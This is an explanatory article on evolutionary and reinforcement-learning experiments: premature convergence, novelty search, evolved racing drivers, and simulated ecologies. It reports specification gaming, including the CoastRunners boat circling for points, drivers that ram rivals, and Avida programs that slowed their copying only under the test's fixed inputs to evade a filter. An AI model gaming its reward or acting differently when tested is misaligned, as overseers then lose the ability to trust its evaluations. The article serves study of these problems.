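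Lehman and Stanley also tested novelty search outside mazes, on a simulated two-legged robot. The robot covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds when evolved with novelty search and 2.88 metres when they selected for distance. More than 40% of the runs that selected for distance settled on robots that took fewer than four steps. But novelty search isn't designed to improve a solution once it has found one, and Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that it is simply better than following an objective. They suggest using it to find a rough solution, then refining it with a fitness score.

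Novelty search also beat distance-based fitness in a harder maze that Gravina and colleagues designed, succeeding in 85 of 100 runs while fitness failed in all 100. Their own method, surprise search, succeeded in 99. It predicts where robots will stop next by extrapolating from where the last two generations stopped, and rewards robots that stop somewhere else.

### Species, niches and MAP-Elites

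Most other ways of keeping a population varied retain the fitness score but restrict which robots compete with each other, an approach called niching. One form, fitness sharing, divides a robot's fitness by the number of robots similar to it. If 200 robots stop in the dead end with a fitness of 260, each gets 260/200 = 1.3. Five robots on the first leg of the detour with a fitness of 110 get 110/5 = 22 each, so they now have the advantage.

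Fitness sharing only works here if the program judges similarity by where the robots stop. NEAT also shares fitness, but it compares the robots' networks. The 200 robots in the dead end might belong to 20 species of 10, each species with different wiring. Each robot's shared fitness would then be 260/10 = 26, and the robots in the dead end would again have the advantage. Networks with different structures can produce the same behaviour, which is why NEAT's species were not enough to prevent convergence in the hard maze.

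MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells and keeps the best robot found so far in each cell. It picks robots from occupied cells, mutates them and tests the offspring. A new robot enters the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score. If each cell is a patch of the maze floor, a robot on the detour never competes with one in the dead end. MAP-Elites is called a quality-diversity method because it looks for solutions that are both good and varied.

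| Method | What it protects | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Speciation in NEAT | New network structures | Different networks behave alike |
| Fitness sharing by behaviour | Uncommon behaviours with a tolerable score | The stepping stone's score is too low |
| Novelty search | Behaviours unlike earlier ones | Too many new behaviours are irrelevant |
| MAP-Elites | The best example of each behaviour | The cells don't separate the behaviours that matter |

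Random mutation also becomes inefficient when a network has many weights. *Assessing Quality-Diversity Neuro-Evolution Algorithms Performance in Hard Exploration Problems* (Chalumeau, Flajolet and colleagues, 2022) reports that MAP-Elites with ordinary mutation and crossover can't evolve good controllers for such networks. In one of its test tasks, a simulated four-legged ant must run forwards but starts in front of a trap. QD-PG, a quality-diversity method that uses gradients to seek both reward and novelty, did best, with a median score of 1,540 over five runs. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC, reached 1,131 and 1,075. Reinforcement learning can therefore get stuck as evolution does, because a single learner can keep refining a policy that will never solve the task.

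### Robots that share a charger

Survival can be a deceptive goal. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) simulated five robots that had to share one charging station. Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy and used 5 units a second with its motors off, or 10 at full speed. The station supplied 100 units a second, enough for all five, but had room for only one robot at a time. A trial lasted 250 seconds, so a robot that never recharged would run out of energy even if it never moved.

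The group's fitness is

F = 0.9 × (share of robots alive at the end) + 0.1 × (average energy during the trial, as a share of the maximum)

In early generations, almost no group has a survivor, so the first term alone would give nearly all of them zero. The researchers added the second term so that groups without survivors could still receive different scores. But this term rewards standing still. A motionless robot lasts 200 seconds, and its energy averages 40% of the maximum over the trial. A robot that searches at full speed without finding the station lasts 100 seconds and averages 20%. Five motionless robots therefore score 0.04, and five unsuccessful searchers score 0.02. Selection favours the motionless ones, which have little chance of finding the station.

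In 10 of 30 runs with this fitness, the robots came close to the maximum score. In another 10, no group evolved in which even one robot reliably survived. The robots in the low-scoring runs either barely moved until they died, or moved slowly until one found the station and stayed there while the others ran out of energy.

Novelty search did better when it described each group by its number of survivors and the average energy of the robots still alive. Four or five robots usually survived in its best groups. In some of these groups, a robot left the charging station when another approached, and in others it left once it had charged enough.

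Gomes and colleagues then added the robots' speed and their distance from the station to the description, and the results became significantly worse. A group could now count as new by moving at an unusual speed, even if all its members died. The original description, which had worked, used almost the same quantities as the fitness function. Novelty search avoided premature convergence here, but the experimenters still had to choose which differences counted.

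In a second task, seven robots had to gather in one place. The fitness score was not deceptive in this task, and novelty search at best matched fitness-based evolution. But novelty search also found strategies that fitness-based evolution missed, such as following the walls. Heading for the walls initially moves the robots further apart, which lowers their score until they also evolve a way to meet.

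### Solving the maze without measuring novelty

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, argue that evolution can solve deceptive problems without an explicit measure of diversity. They divide the maze into regions and score each robot separately for its progress towards the exit in each region. They then choose parents by lexicase selection, which puts the regions in a new random order for each parent and keeps only the robots with the best score in the first region. If several robots are tied, it compares their scores in the second region, and so on.

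For example, a robot might lose ground at first but then make more progress than any other in a far corner of the maze. Its total score may be poor, but it becomes a parent whenever that corner comes first in the order.

With 4, 16 or 64 regions, this method solved a deceptive maze and found the best solution sooner than MAP-Elites. With 16 or 64 regions, it also beat MAP-Elites at finding a knight's tour, a route that takes a chess knight to every square of the board exactly once. But lexicase selection with a single overall score failed to solve the maze.

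That failure shows that evolution still needed a varied population, even though it did not need a reward for being different. Lexicase selection maintains this variety by changing the order in which it considers the scores each time it selects a parent. The paper's title therefore claims more than the experiments show. Dividing the maze into regions might also give the program the same information about position as the cells in MAP-Elites, so Boldi and colleagues tested dividing each trial into periods of time instead. The method did about as well in the deceptive maze. The comparison covers only two kinds of deceptive problem, with ten runs per method, and does not include novelty search.

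### Sub-populations at Waymo and DeepMind

Commercial developers have run into the same problem. The 2019 article *How Evolutionary Selection Can Train More Capable Self-Driving Cars* describes how the self-driving company Waymo and the AI laboratory DeepMind used population-based training, in which several networks learn in parallel by ordinary gradient methods. At intervals, the program replaces weaker networks with copies of stronger ones and slightly changes the copies' training settings, such as how much they adjust their weights at each step.

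The network drew boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in sensor data. It did not drive a car, and its training did not depend on a simulated car surviving. The companies reported that it produced 24% fewer false detections than a version engineers had tuned by hand, while still detecting a high proportion of its targets.

Frequent comparisons favour networks that improve quickly over those that would be better in the end. To give slow starters more time, the companies divided the population into sub-populations called niches and let networks compete only within their own niche. They also tried fitness sharing. The 24% figure is for the training method as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the niches contributed.

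### How to tell a stall from success

When the best fitness in a population stops rising, the population may have found an excellent policy or got stuck with a poor one. Low diversity does not show which has happened, because copies of an excellent policy are also alike. An experimenter who knows the maximum score can easily tell. For example, a maze robot needs a fitness of at least 295 to succeed, so a population that stays at 260 is stuck. Most tasks have no known maximum, so the experimenter has to look at other measurements.

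Large differences between separate runs can be a sign of premature convergence. A third of the charging-station runs came near the top score and a third achieved almost nothing, so the low-scoring runs must have missed something that the others found. Another test is to choose parents at random. If choosing them by score does no better, as in the hard maze, the score is not guiding the search.

Measuring which behaviours a population has tried also helps. Researchers who use MAP-Elites report coverage, the share of cells that contain at least one solution. If fitness is flat but coverage is still growing, the search may still find a better solution. If neither is growing and large parts of the maze are unvisited, a stall is more likely. Counting species in NEAT would not reveal this, because 20 species can all be in the same dead end.

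A longer run can show whether the search is merely slow. In the medium maze, fitness-based search took three times as long as novelty search, but it succeeded in every run. The most informative test is to try a different selection method on the same task. In the harder maze that Gravina and colleagues designed, all 100 fitness-based runs failed, but novelty search and surprise search succeeded, which showed that a robot with the same sensors and time limit could reach the exit.

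## Drivers trained in simulated races

On a racetrack, unlike in the maze, the designer knows the route and can score drivers by how far they travel along it. The designer can also reward drivers for their lead over a rival or for hitting targets along the way, and drivers trained with these rewards drive differently.

### Racing against the clock

In *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing*, Togelius and Lucas (2005) evolved drivers for a simulated radio-controlled toy car on a walled track. A driver could apply forward, backward or no power while steering left, right or straight ahead, which gave it nine possible commands. Five aim points marked the route. A driver's score was the number of aim points it reached in the right order within 500 time steps, plus a fraction for its progress towards the next, so a full lap was worth 5.

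The best drivers were neural networks with six inputs. One input was constant, one gave the car's speed, and one gave the angle between the car's heading and the next aim point. The other three came from wall sensors, each of which detected the nearest wall along a straight line. The sensors' directions and ranges evolved together with the network's weights. In each generation, the program replaced the worse half of 100 drivers with copies of the better half, then mutated all but the best two.

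Togelius and Lucas also evolved drivers that had other information, or none. The table gives the average score of the best driver from each of ten runs, first with the car always starting in the same position and then with varied starts.

| What the driver had to go on | Same start | Varied start |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of 500 commands | 2.23 | 1.36 |
| The time, fed to a network | 2.72 | 0.17 |
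| Exact position, speed and heading, fed to a network | 2.94 | 1.84 |
| Speed, wall sensors and aim-point sensor | 13.59 | 12.40 |
| The same without wall sensors | 11.76 | 7.02 |
| The same without the aim-point sensor | 10.97 | 11.33 |

The network in the third row had exact coordinates but no direct information about the walls, and its car always got stuck on one eventually. Wall sensors mattered most when the start varied, because a car without them often hit a wall it hadn't approached in the same way before.

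The best driver of all scored 16.04, more than three laps. It cut corners very closely and hit walls only where the rebound helped. Ten people who tried the game several times had an average best score of 11.86, and one of them reached 15.97.

Even this simple score had a loophole. One network whose only input was the car's coordinates scored over 6 by driving into the walled box in the middle of the track. From there it got close enough to the aim points across the wall to raise its score without going around the track.

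### From one track to eight

A driver evolved on one track may not be able to drive on others. Togelius (2007) tested this on eight tracks of varying difficulty in his doctoral thesis, *Optimization, Imitation and Innovation*. He measured fitness in laps and called a driver proficient if it averaged at least 1.5 laps in the time allowed.

When he evolved drivers separately on each track, ten runs produced between two and nine proficient drivers on each of the first six tracks and none on the last two. These drivers usually failed on other tracks. For example, one that covered 2.37 laps on track 5 covered at most 0.20 on any other.

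Drivers evolved on six tracks at once never averaged more than one lap. Togelius had more success when he started with a single track and added another each time the best driver's average reached 1.5 laps. Some runs still failed, but one produced a driver that averaged about two laps over the six tracks. A population that faces every track from the start may have no driver good enough on all of them to build on, whereas adding tracks one at a time lets drivers improve in steps.

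The general driver still couldn't get around track 7, covering only about a fifth of a lap. But when Togelius evolved it further on that track alone, all ten runs produced a proficient driver, although no run starting from scratch had done so. He did not know why. The general driver's low score on the track did not reflect how few changes it needed.

In these experiments, a bug prevented the aim-point sensor from distinguishing a point ahead of the car from one behind it, so cars sometimes turned round and drove the wrong way. In later experiments with a working sensor, networks that had evolved on one track became proficient on all eight within 50 more generations in every run. The bug may therefore have caused some of the difficulty of the two hardest tracks.

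### Racing against another car

Togelius then put two cars on the track. Each had eight sensors, and evolution could make each sensor detect either walls or the other car. A driver that had evolved alone covered 2.61 laps by itself, but only 1.23 when it raced a copy of itself. The two cars usually collided soon after the start, and one or both hit a wall or ended up facing the wrong way.

To evolve drivers against each other, he used two measures. Progress was the distance a driver covered, and its lead was that distance minus its opponent's. After rescaling both to the range from −1 to 1, the program combined them:

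fitness = p × progress + (1 − p) × lead

With p = 1, a driver gains nothing by slowing its opponent down. With p = 0, holding the opponent back by a lap is worth as much as driving a lap further. Togelius tried five values of p, with ten runs for each:

| Weight on progress, p | Laps alone | Laps against a driver from the same group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 2.09 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 1.56 |
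| 0.75 | 2.32 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Drivers that evolved with p at 0 or 0.25 often tried to collide with their rivals. In one race, a car pushed its rival into a wall, and in another it got the rival to turn around and drive the track backwards. Drivers that had evolved alone also crashed into other cars, but only because they had never needed to avoid them. Evolving with an opponent also made drivers more cautious. They took corners more slowly and rarely reached top speed.

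In *Generating Diverse Opponents with Multiobjective Evolution*, Agapitos, Togelius and colleagues later described the drivers selected purely for their lead as "quite worthless in the absence of an opponent." In the table, however, these drivers covered only about 11% less distance on an empty track than the drivers selected purely for progress.

Togelius also noticed that the sensors for detecting cars tended to point backwards, and concluded that it seemed more important for a driver to know what was behind it than what was ahead. But the few car sensors in drivers that had evolved alone also pointed backwards, even though there were no other cars on the track to detect. Wall sensors, which every driver needs, may have taken up the forward directions.

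When drivers that had evolved alone raced drivers that had evolved against opponents, the solo drivers covered more distance on average than those from any of the five competitive groups. They often pulled away before a collision could happen. A human player could beat the solo drivers by knocking them into a wall, where they got stuck, and could beat most of the others by accelerating hard at the start. *Arms races and car races* (Togelius and Lucas, 2006), which first reported the experiments, gives two limits on progress in its abstract. Drivers specialised against opponents like themselves, and their networks could react only to what the sensors detected at that moment, so a car stuck against a wall, for example, never learned to back away.

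### Nine populations of drivers

A year later, Togelius tried a wider range of opponents, much as Sims had suggested for his creatures. Drivers now had to drive to a series of points, choosing between heading for the current point and going straight to the next one. Togelius evolved nine populations together, each with a different kind of controller, and tested every driver against drivers from the other populations.

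He then compared some of the best drivers he could find from each kind of training. The scores are averages over 500 races.

| Training and controller | Alone | Against a weak hand-written driver | Against a medium-strength network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, two-part network | 18.50 | 2.80 | 3.20 |
| Alone, large network with memory | 17.35 | 4.91 | 6.54 |
| One population, two-part network | 16.38 | 6.96 | 13.20 |
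| One population, large network with memory | 16.64 | 11.08 | 11.68 |
| Nine populations, simple network | 17.40 | 11.85 | 12.73 |
| Nine populations, two-part network | 16.49 | 9.52 | 13.37 |

The driver with the best score on an empty track was the worst against both opponents. The drivers from nine populations scored a point or two lower alone but several times higher against a rival. Training with opponents clearly produced better racers here, unlike in the first two-car experiments. The effect of the number of populations is harder to judge, because the runs with nine lasted 500 generations and the others only 200. Togelius also did not test two populations, so he made no general claim that more are better.

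The large networks with memory learned fastest when they evolved alone, but finished last when they shared the race with eight other kinds of controller. Togelius suspected that they settled on a strategy early, while their opponents were still poor, and then could not improve without first getting worse. Slower learners had to develop against opponents that already drove well. He had not tested this explanation, which would be premature convergence caused by weak early competition.

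### The boat that went in circles

In the driving experiments, reaching the same aim point again required another lap, whereas the targets in the boat-racing game CoastRunners reappeared on their own. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent trained on the game's score. Players understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would reflect good racing.

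The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race. It scored 20% higher on average than human players. According to OpenAI, no boat could have scored as much by completing the course normally.

Invented numbers can show when such a loop earns more points than finishing the race. Suppose a boat has reached the lagoon and has 100 seconds of the course left. If it continues, it will hit 30 more targets worth 10 points each and get 100 points for finishing, 400 in all. If it stays, each loop takes 5 seconds and earns 30 points. The 14th loop takes it past 400, to 420 points after 70 seconds, and after 100 seconds it has 600.

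In general, a loop with k targets beats finishing if

k × v × T / L > N × v + B

where v is the value of a target, T is the time the run allows, L is the time per loop, N is the number of targets left on the course, and B is the bonus for finishing. Finishing ends the boat's income, but every extra second adds to the income from the loop. A larger bonus therefore works only if it suits the length of the run:

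| Length of the run | Value of looping | Finishing bonus needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 600 | More than 300 |
| 300 seconds | 1,800 | More than 1,500 |
| Unlimited, with γ = 0.99 per second | 600 | More than about 1,120 |
| Unlimited, without discounting | Unlimited | No bonus is large enough |

In the third row, the loop earns 6 points a second forever, which has a discounted value of 6 / (1 − 0.99) = 600. The 300 points along the course are worth only 190 because they arrive over 100 seconds, and each point of the bonus is worth 0.37 because it arrives at the end. The bonus must therefore be at least (600 − 190) / 0.37, or about 1,120 using unrounded values.

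Making the targets reappear more slowly would also solve the problem. If they took 10 seconds to reappear, the boat could earn only 300 points in 100 seconds, less than the 400 for finishing. The two choices would earn the same score if the targets took 7.5 seconds. The boat's behaviour thus depends on how quickly the targets return, just as the number of foragers in an energy-budget world depends on how quickly food regrows.

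DeepMind (2020) treats the points as reward shaping, which means giving an agent intermediate rewards to help it learn a difficult task. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward gives every state a value Φ, and pays the agent for the change in that value at each step:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If Φ is the distance covered along the course and there is no discounting, a boat earns points for moving forward and loses the same number for moving back, so a full circle earns zero. With discounting, the total over n steps is γⁿΦ(final state) − Φ(first state), which still doesn't depend on the route between the two states.

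This remedy adds extra points to a main reward, so the main reward must be sensible. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score, and the agent had no separate reward for winning. OpenAI instead suggested learning from human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or having people judge the agent's runs. It thought very little feedback might have stopped the circling. It also suggested inferring a reward from many similar games, but warned that this could go wrong too. An agent that has played games where leaving the road has only a small penalty might treat it as unimportant where the consequences are more serious.

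### Racing manners in Gran Turismo

Racing against people adds demands that distance and points can't measure. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of GT Sophy, an agent that races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo, which reproduces the control problems of real race cars. Drivers must pass and block opponents while their tyres are close to losing grip. According to Scimex's *A robot can race faster than the world's best in Gran Turismo*, the agent learned to accelerate and brake efficiently, and to find another path when a rival blocked its way.

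The agent was fast enough to beat champions, but it also had to follow what Wurman and colleagues call "imprecisely defined human norms." A driver should race hard without causing a crash, and people who agree on this may still disagree about who caused a particular crash.

Competition does not teach such norms, because a collision can improve a driver's result. Suppose that two equal drivers each cover 2.3 laps in a clean race. If one rams the other at the start, it covers only 1.6 laps, but its rival covers 0.4. Ramming has cost the aggressor 0.7 laps and given it a lead of 1.2. Under Togelius's formula, leaving out the rescaling, a clean race is worth 2.3p and ramming is worth

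1.6p + 1.2(1 − p) = 1.2 + 0.4p

Ramming is therefore advantageous whenever p is below about 0.63, and more practice only makes the driver better at it. Competition discourages contact that hurts both cars equally, since an aggressor that also stops at 0.4 laps gains no lead. But a skilled driver can learn to hit other cars in ways that hurt them more than its own.

If only the lead counts, a contact penalty of more than 1.2 makes this collision a net loss of points. The designer must then decide which car to penalize. Penalizing both takes points from the victim of a ramming, and a driver may learn to give way to everyone. Penalizing only the car behind lets the one in front brake on purpose. A fair rule depends on who was entitled to the space, which people find hard to define.

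Selecting against crashes can also fail to produce careful drivers. Agapitos and colleagues evolved drivers by keeping those that best balanced high progress with few wall collisions. They hoped for careful drivers but got fast ones that crashed into walls while turning. When they also selected for frequent changes between accelerating and braking, some cars avoided the walls. One of these drove smoothly without touching a wall, but it kept to a constant low speed and did not get far.

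*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems. It lists GT Sophy among the agents that outperformed top professionals and among those that discarded established human strategies. It argues that the search that finds a new racing strategy can just as easily find a way to satisfy a badly written reward. It also reports that newer models trained on internet-scale data have not solved this problem and can make it worse. The anecdotes can't show how often this happens, though most come directly from the researchers involved.

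## Populations that live and reproduce on an energy budget

Worlds that run only on an energy budget award no points, so agents cannot exploit a score as the boat in CoastRunners did by circling to collect points. A programmer still decides how much energy food provides, how much a movement uses and which agent supplies a newborn's energy, and agents can evolve to exploit a mistake in any of these rules. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, note that researchers mostly use worlds without a score to study evolution, and seldom to build something useful.

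### PolyWorld

*Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a simulated ecology that Yaeger wrote at Apple in the early 1990s. Its organisms live on a flat plane where food grows at random. The program draws the world from each organism's viewpoint and feeds the organism's neural network one horizontal strip of pixels from that image, the organism's energy level and a random number. Seven output neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the field of view and the brightness of a patch on the organism's front.

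Genes determine an organism's size, strength, top speed, lifespan and the general layout of its neural network. They do not contain the connection weights, which start at random values and change during life through Hebbian learning. This rule strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together.

Every action costs energy, and so does the network itself:

energy used per step = strength × (cost of actions + cost of neurons and connections + fixed drain)

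If the part in brackets comes to 0.8 units, an organism with a strength of 0.5 uses 0.4 units a step and one with a strength of 2 uses 1.6. Strength helps in fights. Large bodies also hit harder and store more energy, but they use more energy to move.

Two organisms mate if they overlap and both activate their mating neurons. A fight needs only one organism to start it. The damage depends on the attacker's size, strength and energy, and on how strongly its fighting neuron fires. Each organism has two energy stores, one for health and one for its value as food. Living uses up both and eating refills both, but an attack reduces only health. When health reaches zero, the organism dies and becomes food containing the energy left in the other store, so a well-fed victim provides more food.

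PolyWorld sometimes uses a fitness score. Until a population can sustain itself through births, the program may add organisms whenever too few remain. Some are random, and others are offspring of the organisms with the highest scores so far for eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy left. Once births sustain the population, selection depends only on survival and reproduction. Some runs never reach that point, and Yaeger describes behaviour only from those that did.

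In an early world whose opposite edges were joined, organisms ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate, and met enough food and partners to sustain themselves. Elsewhere, they ran around the edge of the world, along a path where other runners had died and left food. In a world where falling off the edge was fatal, a population evolved to turn rapidly, which kept it away from the edge but still brought it into contact with food.

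More complex behaviour appeared in some later runs. Organisms sped up or fought back when attacked, and in the most recent simulation they also circled food while eating it and followed one another. Yaeger identified these behaviours by watching the organisms and had not yet analysed the networks that produced them.

### The cannibals' ledger

Yaeger named one recurring group the "indolent cannibals". They stayed close to their parents and offspring, and they mated with, fought, killed and ate one another. They were most common in early versions of PolyWorld, in which parents did not have to give their offspring any energy, so newborns provided what Yaeger calls "an essentially free energy source."

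An example with invented numbers shows why parents could benefit from eating their young. A newborn starts with 50 units of energy, and its parents kill and eat it at once.

| Entry in the parents' account | Free newborn | Parents supply the energy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy given to the newborn | 0 | −50 |
| Mating | −4 | −4 |
| Fighting | −6 | −6 |
| Effort of eating | −2 | −2 |
| Food from the body | +50 | +50 |
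| Balance | +38 | −12 |

When births are free, the parents can repeat this indefinitely without finding any food. When they supply the newborn's energy, they can at best get it back, and they lose what they spent on mating, fighting and eating. If the newborn starts with E units, the parents pay a share s of them and the other costs come to c, their balance is

(1 − s)E − c

With these numbers, the balance stays positive until s reaches 1 − 12/50, or 76%. If the parents had to supply half of the newborn's energy, they would still gain 13 units each time.

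Yaeger changed the rules so that a newborn's energy is the sum of what its two parents give up, with a gene setting the fraction each parent gives. Colonies of cannibals then appeared only occasionally, mostly near the corners of the world, where organisms that moved poorly tended to collect. To find out what the colonies gained, he removed the food that organisms leave when they die. The colonies still evolved, so he concluded that their main advantage was a ready supply of mates.

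The energy accounting therefore explains only part of the behaviour. But births that took no energy from the parents could have helped even a colony that ate nothing. A newborn with 50 units of energy that uses 0.2 per step can live for 250 steps. If it can mate after 100, it may produce several newborns before it dies, each starting with another 50 units that its parents did not supply.

PolyWorld had another possible source of free energy. The experimenter could set a minimum food value for dead organisms. If the minimum is 10 units and an organism dies with a food value of 2, its death creates 8 units of food energy. To check whether energy was conserved, Yaeger plotted the difference between the food energy entering and leaving the world, divided by their sum. If energy is conserved, this figure should settle at zero.

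### Programs that copied slowly when tested

In Avida, another simulated world, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. Programs that perform certain calculations receive more processor time, the equivalent of food in PolyWorld, so they run faster and copy themselves sooner.

Charles Ofria, whose account appears in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Faster copying would have confused the result, so he tried to keep the population from getting any faster. He set up the following filter:

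1. Pause the system whenever a mutation occurs.
2. Run the mutant alone in a test environment and measure how fast it copies itself.
3. Delete it if it is faster than its parent.
4. Otherwise, let it stay in the population.

Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs, but they resumed copying quickly in the main population.

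The filter deleted mutants that copied quickly both in the test and outside it. A mutant that stopped copying when it received those particular inputs passed, without needing to know that it was in a test. It then had an advantage over slower programs, which the filter had protected from faster rivals.

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main world. This helped, but copying rates still increased, because organisms now performed the useful calculations only some of the time. If a calculation raises an organism's copying rate from 1 to 1.5, and the organism performs it half the time, about 50 of 100 such mutants pass the test. In the main world, the survivors copy themselves at an average rate of 1.25. The test halves their number only once, but they copy themselves faster in every generation. After four generations, they have 50 × 1.25⁴ ≈ 122 descendants for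 every 100 that 100 ordinary mutants would have.

Ofria finally tracked copying rates along each line of descent and, as the simulation ran, removed any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer avoid removal by passing a single test.

Organisms in Tom Ray's Tierra (1990), also in the collection, evolved a similar way to save resources. They too are self-copying programs, and the system removes the oldest ones and those that cause the most errors. Some evolved without copying code and ran their neighbours' instead. These parasites were shorter, so copying them took less processor time. Other programs then evolved to capture the parasites' processor time and use it to copy themselves. Ray had written no rule about parasites; they arose because programs could run each other's code.

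### A million steps without a reset

Hamon and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could evolve to forage in a large world that never resets. They ran a grid of 200 by 400 cells for one million time steps, which took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. Yaeger's largest simulations took 13 seconds per step, so a million steps would have taken five months, though his organisms had more elaborate vision.

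The world began with 330 agents and 16,000 items of food, and the program allowed at most 1,000 agents. Each agent sees the food, walls and other agents in the 15 by 15 cells around it, and can stay still or move one cell in any of four directions. Its network has only 2,445 weights, which do not change during its life. But the network is recurrent, meaning it carries some information from one step to the next, so the agent's reactions can depend on what it has recently seen.

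The chance that food appears in an empty cell at a given step is

p = n × c(x) + 0.00005

where n is 0.002 if there is food next to the cell and 0 if there isn't. The climate factor c(x) depends on how far the cell is from the barren edge of the map:

c(x) = (200ˣ + 1) / 201

At the barren edge x is 0, and at the fertile edge it is 1. These formulas give the following average waiting times for new food:

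| Location | Food in a neighbouring cell | No food nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Fertile edge | 488 steps | 20,000 steps |
| Halfway | 4,983 steps | 20,000 steps |
| Barren edge | 14,306 steps | 20,000 steps |

When an agent on fertile ground eats the last item in a patch, the next item there therefore takes about 40 times as long to appear. Leaving some food uneaten matters much less near the barren edge.

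Each agent starts with 3 units of energy, the most it can hold. It uses 0.025 units a step and gains 1 for each item it eats. It dies when its energy has been below zero for 200 steps, or when it is more than 650 steps old. To reproduce, it must keep its energy above a threshold for 140 steps. The offspring then appears in the same cell, with slightly altered weights, and the parent can start working towards another.

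This rule is a minimal criterion. If the threshold is zero, as it is for death, each offspring requires 140 steps, which use 3.5 units of energy. Four offspring require 560 steps and 14 units. The agent is born with 3 units, so about 11 well-timed items are enough. Five offspring would require 700 steps, which is longer than any agent lives.

Under the minimal criterion, extra eating brings no direct benefit. An agent that eats 30 items leaves no more offspring than one that eats 11 at the right times, though it would win if the program ranked agents by how much they ate. An agent that eats when it already has 3 units wastes the food.

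### Booms, crashes and two ways to forage

In the run that Hamon and colleagues analysed most closely, food and population rose and fell in linked cycles, much like prey and predators. Plentiful food let the population grow. The larger population ate the food faster than it grew back, many agents died, and the food recovered. The researchers suggest that plentiful food allows variety to build up among the agents, which then compete more severely when food is scarce.

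Shortages can be severe. At its limit of 1,000 agents, the population uses 25 units a step. If the agents have eaten every patch, the whole map grows only about 80,000 × 0.00005 = 4 items a step, which is enough to keep 160 agents alive if they find every item.

Early in the run, when food was abundant, most agents moved a lot. After about 200,000 steps, as food became scarcer, agents that stayed in one place became more common, and both strategies coexisted from then on. The agents that kept moving travelled mostly in straight lines and ate isolated food items as they came across them. Those that stayed put waited near a patch of food, ate occasionally and let the rest spread.

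The researchers measured movement by comparing an agent's position at the start and end of 50 steps. An agent that walked in a circle and returned would count as stationary, but they also watched the simulation and saw agents waiting beside food.

In an earlier experiment in a similar world, agents reproduced according to their fitness and one strategy took over. Hamon and colleagues point out the difference. But the earlier agents also had simpler networks, so the comparison can't show that the minimal criterion preserved both strategies. The methods for keeping maze robots varied had to protect unusual behaviour deliberately. In the forager world, two types of food supply may have been enough to maintain variety, since scattered items fed the travellers and patches fed those that waited.

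In a second run, by contrast, travellers made up most of the population, and waiting foragers appeared only for short periods. Earlier agents had eaten nearly all the patches, so the survivors lived on scattered items. This change to the map favoured agents that kept moving.

The population or its food supply collapsed in the other three of the five runs, which differed only in their random starting conditions (seeds). The researchers had to tune the settings to find a stable world. They conclude that agents selected by a minimal criterion can learn to forage sustainably. But their main evidence is a single run, and the collapses show that the criterion alone does not prevent overeating. Even in that run, much of the map stayed bare, with patches surviving only in some corners. Hamon and colleagues call this a local tragedy of the commons, in which individuals ruin a shared resource because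 each gains by taking more of it.

### Eating less when there is more

To find out whether individual agents adjusted to the food around them, the researchers took 50 from the end of the main run and tested each one alone in small worlds with different amounts of food. Food did not grow back in these tests, and the agents could not reproduce. The researchers divided each test into periods of 20 steps and calculated

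G = C / T

where T is the number of periods in which the agent saw food and C is the number in which it ate some. If an agent sees food in 8 periods and eats in 6 of them, its greediness G is 0.75. Eating one item or five in the same period counts the same, so G measures how often an agent eats when it could, and says little about how much it takes.

Nine of the 50 agents were significantly less greedy in the world with plenty of food than in the one with little. At the 5% significance level, two or three agents might show such a difference by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain all nine. Saving food brought these agents no benefit, because nothing grew back. They were probably applying a habit that had worked in the main simulation, where a plentiful patch of food would spread. Sparse food spreads slowly, so eating it and leaving may be the better choice.

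The other 41 showed no significant difference, and Hamon and colleagues take them to be the travellers. But these tests did not classify agents by how they moved, and they could have missed a small difference in greediness.

The researchers then let the agents reproduce in the world with plenty of food. Newborns appeared after 20 steps rather than the 140 listed for the main run, and agents ate significantly more on average than they had without newborns. The same happened at the other food levels. According to the researchers, waiting foragers become greedier when they have competitors. This makes sense, because an agent that leaves food for later can lose it to a neighbour. But the average covers all the tested agents, so it doesn't show how much the waiting foragers changed.

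The increase did not last. After the initial rush, agents spread out and again stayed beside food without eating it. Offspring are born next to their parents, so some of the food an agent leaves may go to its descendants. Hamon and colleagues leave open whether this helped restraint evolve.

### What a reset hides

When a program resets the world after each generation, the length of a trial can determine which behaviour looks best. Suppose a greedy agent and a restrained one each have their own patch, which starts with 100 items and grows by 2% at every step. The greedy agent eats 5 items a step, and the restrained one eats 2.

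| Length of the trial | Eaten by the greedy agent | Eaten by the restrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 125 | 50 |
| 100 steps | 129 | 200 |
| 1,000 steps | 129 | 2,000 |

The greedy agent empties its patch at step 26 and gets nothing more. The restrained agent eats exactly as much as grows and overtakes it after 65 steps. If every trial ends after 25 steps and the next generation gets a full patch, selection will strongly favour the greedy agent, and nobody will see its patch run out.

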